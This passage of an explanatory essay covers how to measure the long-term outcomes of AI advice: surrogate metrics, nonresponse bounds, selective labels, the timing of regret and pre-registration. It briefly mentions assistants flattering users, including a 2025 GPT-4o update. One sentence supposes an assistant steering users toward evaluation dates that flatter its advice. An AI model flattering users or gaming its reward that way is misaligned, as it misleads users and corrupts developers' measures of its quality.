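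This is less reassuring for AI advice than it sounds, because the exceptions include changes to content quality. For some users, Facebook removed ranking rules that held back clickbait and similar material. These users were more active on most measures after a month, but less active than other users after two years. When YouTube made trashy, tabloid-style videos less prominent, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months. Adding flattery is a similar change, since it makes advice more attractive but less useful. The experts also conceded that little systematic evidence is public, and that companies usually stop tests early when the results look very good or very bad.

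*Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt at Google to train a system on surrogates. The researchers studied two million occasional visitors to a very large recommendation platform. Only 2.3% became frequent visitors within five months, too few to train on directly, so the researchers looked for behaviour in the first four weeks that predicted this outcome. Given one person who became a frequent visitor and one who didn't, their model picked the right one 69% of the time. Among people who had started with similar amounts of use, it was right only 57% to 63% of the time.

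They chose two surrogates, the variety of topics a person viewed and how soon the person returned to the home page. In one live test, the system earned a larger reward for recommendations that widened a person's range of topics, and in another, for recommendations followed by a quick return. Visits increased in both tests. The second result is unsurprising, because returning soon is nearly the same as visiting often.

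In a Meta study, *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked users right after a video how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. Adding the answers to a model that already used past behaviour raised its accuracy in predicting next-day return from 78% to 83%. Adding answers about whether the video had been worth their time made no difference.

Meta then trained a second model to predict the answer for every video, and ranked videos higher or lower accordingly. In a 14-day test, visits per user rose by 0.03% and "not interested" clicks fell by 2.6%. The 2025 version of the paper presents the question as a way to capture long-term satisfaction. In the 2026 version, Bakhshi and colleagues refer more cautiously to return to the platform, and acknowledge that one day and 14 days are too short to establish longer-run value to users.

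### Updating a forecast as results arrive

*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2026) describes a Spotify method that uses early results without treating them as final. The goal was to recommend podcasts that people would keep listening to, measured by the number of days a person listened to a show in the 60 days after discovering it. An ordinary bandit algorithm could not learn anything about a new show for two months.

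Their algorithm instead forecasts each show's average listening on each of the 60 days and tracks how uncertain those forecasts are. It bases the starting forecasts on data from older shows, including how strongly listening on one day correlates with listening on later days. As each day's figures arrive, the algorithm revises the forecasts for all remaining days.

In a simplified case, each show has one early result and one final result, both measured in standard deviations from the average show. Suppose the two results had a correlation of 0.6 among older shows, and a new show's early result is 1.

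| Evidence so far | Forecast of the final result | Standard deviation of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Early result from a few listeners | 0.3 | 0.91 |
| Early result from a great many listeners | 0.6 | 0.80 |

The middle row has so few listeners that chance accounts for half of the variation in early results, so the forecast moves half as far. The algorithm draws a random value from each show's forecast and recommends the show with the highest value. Shows with uncertain forecasts sometimes get a high draw, so the algorithm still recommends them some of the time until more data makes their forecasts more certain.

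Zhang and colleagues compared the updating algorithm with other approaches in simulations based on real listening records for 200 podcasts. An algorithm that used only whether people came back on the second day kept choosing the wrong shows however long it ran. One that waited for the full 60 days of results did about as badly until they arrived. The updating algorithm did almost as well as a hypothetical one that had all 60 days of results immediately, but it lost most of its advantage when the researchers replaced the forecast learned from older shows with an uninformative one.

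Spotify then ran a two-month test among hundreds of millions of users, using a version that ranked shows without deliberately experimenting. Compared with a system that waited 60 days, this version increased later listening days per recommendation by more than 50% for recently released shows and by 7% for all shows. People discovered slightly fewer shows per recommendation overall, so the test would have looked like a small failure if judged by discoveries alone.

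A developer could forecast the one-year satisfaction of each new version of an assistant in the same way. The forecast for the flattering version would still be too high at first, but the developer would correct it as later ratings came in. A developer who relied only on thumbs-up clicks would never discover the error. Making the starting forecast would be harder, because the one in the simulations came from 200 earlier podcasts with complete records, and no developer has followed the users of 200 earlier assistants for a year.

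### Whether returning means being satisfied

Most of these services measure success by whether people come back. This makes sense for a podcast, since people who enjoy a show will usually want the next episode, but someone who gets good advice about a debt may have no reason to return. If one assistant settles 80% of debt problems in a single conversation and another settles 50%, and everyone whose problem remains comes back within a month while no one else does, the return rate is 20% for the better assistant and 50% for the worse one.

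Return visits do carry some information. Zeelenberg and Pieters found that customers who regretted using a service tended to switch to another. Sigerson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results less relevant for some users. At first these people put more effort into refining their searches, which could have looked like greater engagement. But they gradually lost confidence and came back less often, so visits did reflect quality over a long enough period.

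People can tell within seconds whether a search has found what they wanted, but they may not know for years whether advice was good. Someone who never finds out that it was bad has no reason to stop using the chatbot. Even for videos, people's answers to Meta's question about whether a video was worth their time didn't help predict whether they returned the next day.

Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) argues that holding people's attention is not enough to show that a service gives them long-term value. As a check, it proposes that outsiders survey users about regret. Such surveys can also reach people who have stopped using the service, whom measures of current use leave out.

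Developers could also look at why people return to an assistant. If Ruth comes back with a question about a mortgage, she probably trusts the assistant, though her trust may be misplaced. Her daily requests for help with job applications aren't evidence of that trust.

### People who do not reply

Suppose a developer contacts 1,000 people one year after they received advice. Of these, 600 reply, and 90 of them (15%) regret their decision. Reporting a regret rate of 15% for the whole group assumes that the 400 who didn't reply regret their decisions at the same rate.

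Without that assumption, the developer can still calculate the lowest and highest possible regret rates. If none of the 400 people who didn't reply regret their decision, the rate is 90 out of 1,000, or 9%. If all of them do, it is 490 out of 1,000, or 49%. The gap is 40 percentage points because 40% of the answers are missing, so contacting more people would not narrow it unless a larger share replied.

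Comparisons are even less certain. Suppose that 600 of another assistant's 1,000 users also reply, and 10% of them report regret. That assistant's true regret rate is between 6% and 46%. The first assistant's rate could therefore be anything from 37 points lower to 43 points higher, so we can't tell from the replies alone which assistant leaves more users with regrets.

The best remedy is to get more replies. If 95% had answered, as in the British trial of GPT-4o, the limits in the original example would be about 14% and 19%. When that isn't possible, the developer can pick 100 of the 400 silent users at random and try much harder to reach them, by telephone or with a larger payment. If all 100 answer and 25 report regret, the estimate for everyone is 60% × 15% + 40% × 25% = 19%. If only 80 answer, the limits are about 8 points apart instead of 40, before allowing for sampling error.

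Researchers can also narrow the limits by assuming how likely the people they couldn't reach are to feel regret. If those people are between half and twice as likely to feel regret as those who replied, the true rate is between 12% and 21%. Readers who find this assumption too strong can substitute their own.

Reweighting, the more common method, gives extra weight to replies from groups that reply less often. Suppose half of the 1,000 people asked the AI about careers and half asked about health.

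| Subject | People asked | Replies | Replies reporting regret | Weight of each reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careers | 500 | 200 | 50 (25%) | 2.5 |
| Health | 500 | 400 | 40 (10%) | 1.25 |

Each career reply stands for 2.5 people and each health reply for 1.25. The weighted total is 50 × 2.5 + 40 × 1.25 = 175 people out of 1,000, so the estimate rises from 15% to 17.5%.

The weighting corrects for the low number of career replies. It assumes that within each subject, people who replied and people who didn't are equally likely to feel regret. But someone who resigned on a chatbot's advice and is now out of work may not want to answer questions about it. If people with regrets were half as likely to reply as others who had asked about the same subject, the true regret rate would be about 29%, but the weighted estimate would still be 17.5%.

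Researchers usually add more characteristics. Bakhshi and colleagues reweighted their survey by age, region, time on the platform and level of activity, so that respondents closely resembled the whole group on all four. This is good practice, but two people of the same age and habits can still differ in how they feel about a decision and in whether they want to discuss it.

People's early answers are probably more useful than their age or region for predicting missing later answers. If nearly everyone completes a survey at three weeks, the developer can use it to predict the missing answers at one year. Athey and colleagues point out that their surrogate index is a method of this kind, with the later outcome missing for everyone in the experiment. The prediction again assumes that people with the same early answers have similar later outcomes, whether or not they reply later. The developer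 could partly check this assumption with reports from friends, like those Levitt collected.

### Results that nobody can observe

A determined researcher might still get a missing reply. But Ruth's calculated regret depends on the year she would have had at the hospital, which nobody can ever observe.

People who leave a job and people who stay are rarely alike in other ways, so the satisfaction of those who left can be a poor guide to how the others would have felt. Suppose 1,000 people with very similar transcripts ask whether to leave their jobs for a start-up, and 300 do. Most of the 300 have heard from someone inside the start-up that it has plenty of cash, but they never mention this to the assistant. A year later, 80% of the 300 are glad they left. Only 40% of the other 700 would have been glad if they had left too, so the figure for all 1,000 would have been 52%.

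The developer sees only the 80%. It might conclude that the assistant should recommend leaving more often, and so push out people who would have been right to stay. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It arises when they can observe the result of an option only for the people who took it, and the reasons those people took it also affect the result. In the standard example, bail, a court can find out whether defendants it released committed another crime, but not whether those it kept in jail would have. Reweighting doesn't solve the problem here, because the inside information isn't in the transcripts.

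An assistant's own advice can also create the gap. If it always discourages people over sixty from starting a business, few of those who ask will start one, and the developer will have little evidence about whether the advice is too cautious. Zhang and colleagues face a similar limit, since Spotify learns how people respond to a show only if it recommends the show to them. Recommending an unfamiliar podcast as a test carries little risk, but a developer can't tell people at random to resign. The developer could limit random variation to decisions where the arguments are evenly balanced, or use an encouragement design like Levitt's.

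Random variation removes the distortion from inside information, so researchers can estimate the advice's average effect on everyone or on a smaller group, such as people with less than three months' savings. They still can't work out what would have happened to a particular person.

Suppose a trial tells half its participants to leave and half to stay, and a year later 60% of the first group and 50% of the second are satisfied. Advice to leave has raised satisfaction by 10 points. Two very different sets of people could produce this result:

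| Share of people who would be satisfied | If advice to leave harms nobody | If it harms as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| After either piece of advice | 50% | 10% |
| Only if told to leave | 10% | 50% |
| Only if told to stay | 0% | 40% |
| After neither | 40% | 0% |

In both columns, 60% are satisfied after being told to leave and 50% after being told to stay. Advice to leave might therefore harm nobody, or it might harm four in ten people and help five in ten. Enrolling more participants would not show which is true, because each participant receives only one piece of advice.

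If Ruth was in the trial, was told to leave and is dissatisfied, she must belong to one of the last two rows. Advice to stay would certainly have made her satisfied if the right-hand column is correct, but not if the left-hand column is. The trial is therefore consistent with any probability from 0 to 100% that different advice would have made her satisfied.

Studying narrower groups can sometimes give a tighter limit on how many people the advice harmed. If 95% of people with large savings are satisfied after being told to leave, the advice can have left at most 5% of them dissatisfied. Surrogates can also be wrong about individuals, even when they get the average right. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) mentions work by Ma and others that puts an upper limit on how many people could have a good early result that hides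 later harm.

For a few decisions, the result of the other option is on record. An investor who chose one fund over another can look up both prices and calculate the difference exactly, provided the purchase was too small to move the market. Ruth's closest comparison is a former colleague who held a similar post at the hospital and stayed. The colleague's year is some evidence of what Ruth's would have been like if she had stayed, but the colleague might have coped better with being outsourced, or found another job sooner, than Ruth would have.

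## Choosing a time horizon

Even researchers who knew how both options turned out would have to decide when to compare them. Suppose a large group of people ask an AI assistant whether to leave their jobs. It tells a random half to leave and the other half to stay, and everyone follows the advice. On four later dates, researchers ask everyone to rate their satisfaction from 0 to 10.

| Average satisfaction | Three weeks | Six months | Two years | Five years |
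|---|---|---|---|---|
| After leaving | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| After staying | 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

Staying has the higher rating on the first two dates and leaving on the last two. The plain average of the four ratings is higher for staying, at 6.25 to 6.0. But two of the four surveys fall in the first six months, so that short period gets half the weight. If the researchers join the points with straight lines and count every day equally, the average is higher for leaving, at about 6.8 to 5.9.

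The leavers' satisfaction overtakes the stayers' after 18 months. A researcher who stopped at three years would find the leavers more satisfied on that day but less satisfied on average over the whole period. Their average overtakes the stayers' only after about 3.3 years. All of these comparisons are correct, and they use the same people and the same answers.

### Regret for acting and for not acting

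In this example, the drawbacks of leaving come early and the benefits come late. Regret may follow a similar course even when the results don't change.

In a story by Kahneman and Tversky, Mr Paul considers switching his shares to another company but keeps them, while Mr George switches his. Each then learns that he would have been $1,200 better off had he done the opposite. When asked who felt more regret, 92% of people chose George, who had switched. Yet people looking back on their lives seem to complain mostly about things they didn't do.

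Gilovich and Medvec (1994), in *The Temporal Pattern to the Experience of Regret*, proposed that both observations are right because regret over actions fades and regret over inaction lasts or grows. They first confirmed the second observation. Of 60 adults they telephoned, 75% said they regretted things they had not done more than things they had done. When 77 other people described their biggest regrets, 63% of the regrets were failures to act and 37% were actions.

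Eighty students read about Jim, who transfers to another university, and Dave, who considers transferring but stays. Both end up wishing they had done the opposite. Most students (76%) thought Jim would feel more regret on learning of his mistake, but 64% thought Dave would feel more in the long run. Another 32 adults, recruited at places like bus stops and laundries, compared their own worst action with their own worst failure to act. They split almost evenly for the past week, with 53% regretting the action more, but 84% regretted the inaction more over their whole lives.

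Gilovich and Medvec give several reasons why regret might shift over time from things people did to things they didn't do. People do more to repair a bad action, for example by leaving the new job or the new spouse, and they find consolations in what they can't repair. The harm from an action is limited to what happened, while people can keep adding to the benefits they imagine from something they never tried. The fears that held them back also come to look exaggerated. Cornell graduates who had left an average of 3.5 years earlier thought an extra course would have been easier to cope with than current students thought it would be.

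If these explanations are right, early and late surveys both give a distorted measure of regret. Some of the fading of regret over action reflects a real improvement, since a person who left for a bad job and then found a good one has less to regret. But some of the later regret over inaction is about imagined successes that might never have happened.

Kahneman argued that long-term regret over inaction is mostly wistful and doesn't trouble people much. *Varieties of regret* (Gilovich, Medvec and Kahneman, 1998) reports three studies he ran with his opponents to test this. Actions tended to bring "hot" feelings such as anger, while failures to act brought wistfulness and, in some cases, despair. A follow-up survey that only counts how many people have any regret would not distinguish a man who sometimes wonders about a job he turned down from one who is furious with himself for resigning.

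Later studies have found a weaker pattern. Yeung (2021), in *Revisiting the temporal pattern of regret in action and inaction*, repeated four of the five original studies with 988 people recruited online. The story about the two students produced the same reversal, but with smaller majorities of roughly 62% for Jim at first and 58% for Dave later. Asked what they generally regretted more in their lives, roughly 62% chose the things they had not done, down from 75% in the original. When participants compared their single worst action with their single worst failure to act, neither drew a clear majority, over the past week or over a lifetime.

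Richardson and Gilovich (2023), in *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets*, analyzed 2,600 answers from visitors to a Chicago science museum. Of those who considered the last few days, 58% regretted an action more than an inaction, compared with 51% of those who considered their whole lives. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. Even over a lifetime, most people did not regret inaction more. Richardson and Gilovich suspect that many visitors were children, who have had little time to miss opportunities. HealthDay's *Older adults have fewer regrets, study says* describes a study that fits this explanation, in which older adults regretted missed chances more often than wrong actions.

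The strongest evidence against the theory comes from a postal survey by Towers, Williams and colleagues (2016), reported in *What Makes for the Most Intense Regrets?* They asked 500 New Zealanders about the greatest regret of their lives, which was about 22 years old on average. Slightly more people named an inaction (54%), but those who named an action felt more strongly about it (6.3 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.7). This gap nearly disappeared once the researchers controlled for other features of the decision, such as whether it broke the person's own rules. They found no sign that regret over inaction intensifies with time, and argue that earlier researchers had confused how common a regret is with how painful it is.

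Almost none of this research tracks a single regret over time. The studies mostly compare old regrets with recent ones, and people may have forgotten their milder old regrets. In a systematic review of life-regret research summarised in Simply Psychology's *The Relationship Between Life Regrets And Well-Being*, only 10% of the studies followed the same people over time.

### Why early surveys may favour cautious advice

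Suppose a bold assistant tells everyone to act, a cautious one tells everyone to wait, and each is wrong for 30% of its users. A month later, 60% of those who wrongly acted feel regret, compared with 40% of those who wrongly waited. After five years, 50% of each group feel regret. These numbers are invented, but the shift is about as small as the one in the museum.

| | Regret among all users after one month | After five years |
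|---|---|---|
| Bold assistant | 18% | 15% |
| Cautious assistant | 12% | 15% |

A developer who surveyed users after a month would conclude that the bold assistant causes 50% more regret than the cautious one, although both are wrong equally often. If the developer kept whichever version scored better, its assistants would gradually come to recommend waiting. Users who wait are also less likely to find out what they missed, which further lowers the measured regret from cautious advice.

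The bias against advice to act doesn't always appear. In Levitt's coin-toss trial, making a major change left people surer of their decision within two months, though some may just have been relieved to have it over. Researchers should therefore check for the bias by reporting regret separately for people who acted and people who didn't, rather than assume they know its size and subtract it.

### The cost of waiting

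Early surveys can mislead, but after five years the effect of one conversation is hard to separate from everything else that has happened to people.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% level, a trial needs roughly

People per group = 16 / d²

where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. Halving d therefore quadruples the number of people.

Suppose good financial advice gives people a one-time gain of £1,000. Other events, such as a pay rise or a broken boiler, move their savings up or down by about £5,000 a year (one standard deviation), independently from year to year. Independent changes partly cancel out, so their combined spread grows with the square root of time.

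| Years after the advice | Spread from other causes | Effect in standard deviations | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £5,000 | 0.2 | 400 |
| 4 | £10,000 | 0.1 | 1,600 |
| 16 | £20,000 | 0.05 | 6,400 |

The advice has the same benefit after 16 years as after one, but the researchers need 16 times as many people to detect it. If only 30% still reply after 16 years, they must start with over 21,000 people per group to allow for attrition.

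Satisfaction ratings on a scale from 0 to 10 can't keep spreading out over time, but the effect of the advice may shrink as people adapt or reverse their decisions. The effect can also be tiny from the start. In the British trial of GPT-4o, the advice and hobby groups differed by about 0.02 standard deviations in well-being after two to three weeks. If that were the true difference, a trial would need 40,000 people per group to detect it.

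Waiting doesn't always weaken the signal. In the job example, the gap between the groups is three points at three weeks and again at five years, though in the opposite direction. But everyone in that example followed the assistant's advice. If the advice changed only one in ten people's decisions, the gap would be 0.3 points. With a standard deviation of 2 points, researchers would need about 700 people per group to detect it.

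### Models that retire before the results arrive

The assistant may also be withdrawn before the results come in. OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model in the British trial, on 13 May 2024 (*Hello GPT-4o*, 2024). In January 2026, it announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, 21 months after its release (OpenAI, 2026). A two-year follow-up that started on the release date would have ended three months too late to affect what ChatGPT's users got. The trial took place in July 2025, so even a one-year follow-up would have ended five months after the removal. OpenAI still offers versions of GPT-4o to outside developers but plans to shut them down on 14 January 2027.

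Other models were retired sooner. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired Claude Opus 4.1, dated 5 August 2025, exactly a year later. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, about four months after the date of its first version.

After a model is retired, researchers can still contact the people it advised and read the transcripts. But they can no longer ask the model new questions, for example to find out whether it would have given the same advice to someone with less in savings. Anthropic lists the loss of access for "ongoing and comparative studies" among the drawbacks of retiring models. It has committed to preserving the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and hopes to make past models available again, but gives no date.

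The problem is worse for people who consult an assistant regularly. Someone who asked ChatGPT about their marriage every month from 2024 to 2026 will have had advice from several models under one name, and GPT-4o also changed between updates, most notoriously when the April 2025 update made it flatter users. Their satisfaction after two years can't be used to judge any one of these models.

Long studies are therefore better suited to testing a way of advising than a particular product. For example, researchers could randomise whether an assistant asks about a company's cash reserves before recommending a job there. Five years later, developers could apply the result to their current models, as long as users still responded similarly to such questions. A developer deciding on next month's release has to rely on early measurements as surrogates for long-term outcomes and accept the risks.

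### Five rules for setting the date

Researchers could choose a date in at least five ways. The table applies each to the job example, using the straight lines between surveys where necessary. It assumes that the old employer will take people back for six months and that the main uncertainty, whether the new employer survives, lasts two years.

| Rule | Date in the example | After leaving | After staying |
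|---|---|---|---|
| The same fixed date for everyone | One year | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| End of the period in which people can reverse the choice | Six months | 5 | 7 |
| Date by which the main consequences have come | Two years | 7 | 6 |
| Several dates with stated weights | All four, weighted 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% | 6.7 | 5.9 |
| A date the user names when asking | Three years | 7.3 | 5.7 |

Following up at a fixed time after the advice is the simplest method to run and the hardest to manipulate. It works best for a developer who wants to compare two assistants on one common kind of request, such as how to pay off a credit card, where most people's results take a similar time to appear. It suits few of the requests in a mixed set, because one year is far too late to judge a text message to a former partner and too early to judge a degree.

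Surveying people at the end of the reversible period suits purchases with a right of return and tenancies with a break clause, because respondents can still act on their answers, for example by returning a television. But slow consequences come later, and many decisions have no clear deadline for reversal. Being able to reverse a choice may also affect how people feel about it. In *What we regret most . . . and why*, Roese and Summerville (2005) found more intense regret in areas of life where people saw more opportunity for change. Towers and colleagues mention a rival theory that people regret lost opportunities most. A survey just before the deadline could therefore show more or less regret than one just after it, depending on which theory is right.

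When a decision's consequences follow a known timetable, researchers can wait until the main ones have occurred. A person who chose a two-year fixed-rate mortgage can compare its total cost with that of a variable rate when the two years are over. The same rule could work for a training course that leads to an exam. But researchers must decide which consequences are the main ones, and choosing income rather than friendships may change both the date and which option turns out better. Some options also take longer to judge than others. People who stay in a familiar job know within weeks what it is like, while those who leave may need two years, so researchers should use the later date for both groups. Some decisions, such as having a child, have no such date because their main consequences continue for the rest of the person's life.

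For decisions whose drawbacks come early and benefits come late, such as retraining or ending a marriage, it is probably best to survey people at several dates and state the weight given to each. The choice of weights can decide the result. In the example, staying scores 0.25 points higher with equal weights, but leaving scores 0.8 higher with the weights in the table. Because the weights are stated, readers can see this effect, and they can substitute other weights if the researchers publish the result for every date. Repeated surveys also cost more, lose respondents at every round, and may prompt regret.

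The last rule is to ask the user, "When will you be able to tell whether this was the right decision?" This makes most sense when the person has a goal with a deadline. Ruth wanted to buy a flat within three years, so three years from then is a natural time to judge whether a job helped. But people worried about next month's rent may name a date that is too soon, and people are poor at predicting how long their feelings about an event will last. If developers rewarded an assistant for satisfaction on the chosen date, it could also earn more reward by steering users towards a date on which its advice looks good. To prevent that, the question should come before any advice, on a separate form. In a randomised trial, users should also name their dates before the computer assigns them to a group, so that the dates are similar in both groups.

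A researcher can combine these rules. A study of career advice, for example, could survey everyone at six months and two years, and again on the date each person named. The plan would still have to specify which result counts as the main one.

### Counting later years for less

Economists often give later results less weight, which they call discounting. If S(t) is satisfaction t years after the advice, the discounted average is

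Σ δ^t × S(t) / Σ δ^t

with the sums running over every day of the study. A δ of 0.9 means that each year counts for 10% less than the year before. If δ is 1, all years count equally, as in the time-weighted average above.

| Each year counts for less than the last by | Result in the job example |
|---|---|
| 0% | Leaving ahead by 0.84 points |
| 10% | Leaving ahead by 0.59 |
| 30% | Almost level |
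| 50% | Staying ahead by 0.67 |

The usual reasons for discounting don't apply well to follow-up. Money today is worth more than the same amount in five years because people can invest it, but they can't invest satisfaction. A person deciding today may also reasonably give less weight to distant years because they might not live to see them, or because circumstances may change. But once researchers have collected five-year answers, they know how those years went. They may be less sure that the advice caused the difference in satisfaction. In a randomised trial, that doubt already appears as a wider margin of error, so discounting would count it twice.

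The remaining reason to discount later satisfaction is impatience. Some people care more about the near future, and an adviser who respects their wishes may have to take that into account. But then the discount rate should reflect their preferences rather than the researcher's, and they may later reject it. A constant rate also assumes that each year matters less than the one before by the same proportion. No discounting formula can determine how much weight a person's earlier and later selves should get.

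A sensible default is to count all years equally and report how steep the discount would have to be to change the result. Here it is about 30% a year, which few people would defend for their own lives, so the case for leaving is fairly robust over five years. But every study leaves out whatever happens after its last survey, so stopping at six months has the same effect as discounting the remaining four and a half years to zero.

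### Fixing the date before the results

Researchers should commit to whichever rule they choose before they see any results. In the job example, a developer could use accurate two-year figures to argue that its assistant was right to recommend leaving, while a competitor could use equally accurate six-month figures to argue that it was wrong.

This can happen without dishonesty. A researcher who sees the leavers doing badly at six months can easily find good reasons why six months is too early, but probably wouldn't have looked for them if the leavers had been doing well. This is close to outcome bias, in which people judge a decision by its result, except that here the researcher is judging the measurement date.

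Testing on several dates also makes a false positive more likely. Suppose two assistants are equally good. If researchers test for a difference once at the 5% level, they have a 5% chance of finding one that isn't there. If they test on four dates and report whichever result is significant, the chance rises to as much as 19%. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because people who are satisfied on one date tend to be satisfied on the next.

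The remedy is to register a dated public plan before analysing the data. The plan should name the main date, the question, any weights and discount rate, and how to handle people who have not yet acted on their decision. A journal agreed to publish the museum study without seeing its results, but Richardson and Gilovich registered the accepted plan only after they had analysed the data, so the registration alone can't prove that the results didn't influence the plan.

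Researchers can report results from dates outside their plan, as long as they label them as additional. They should also watch for serious harm from the first week and write down in advance what would make them stop the study. For example, if people who follow an assistant's advice about their medication start going to hospital, researchers should not wait for the two-year survey to act.
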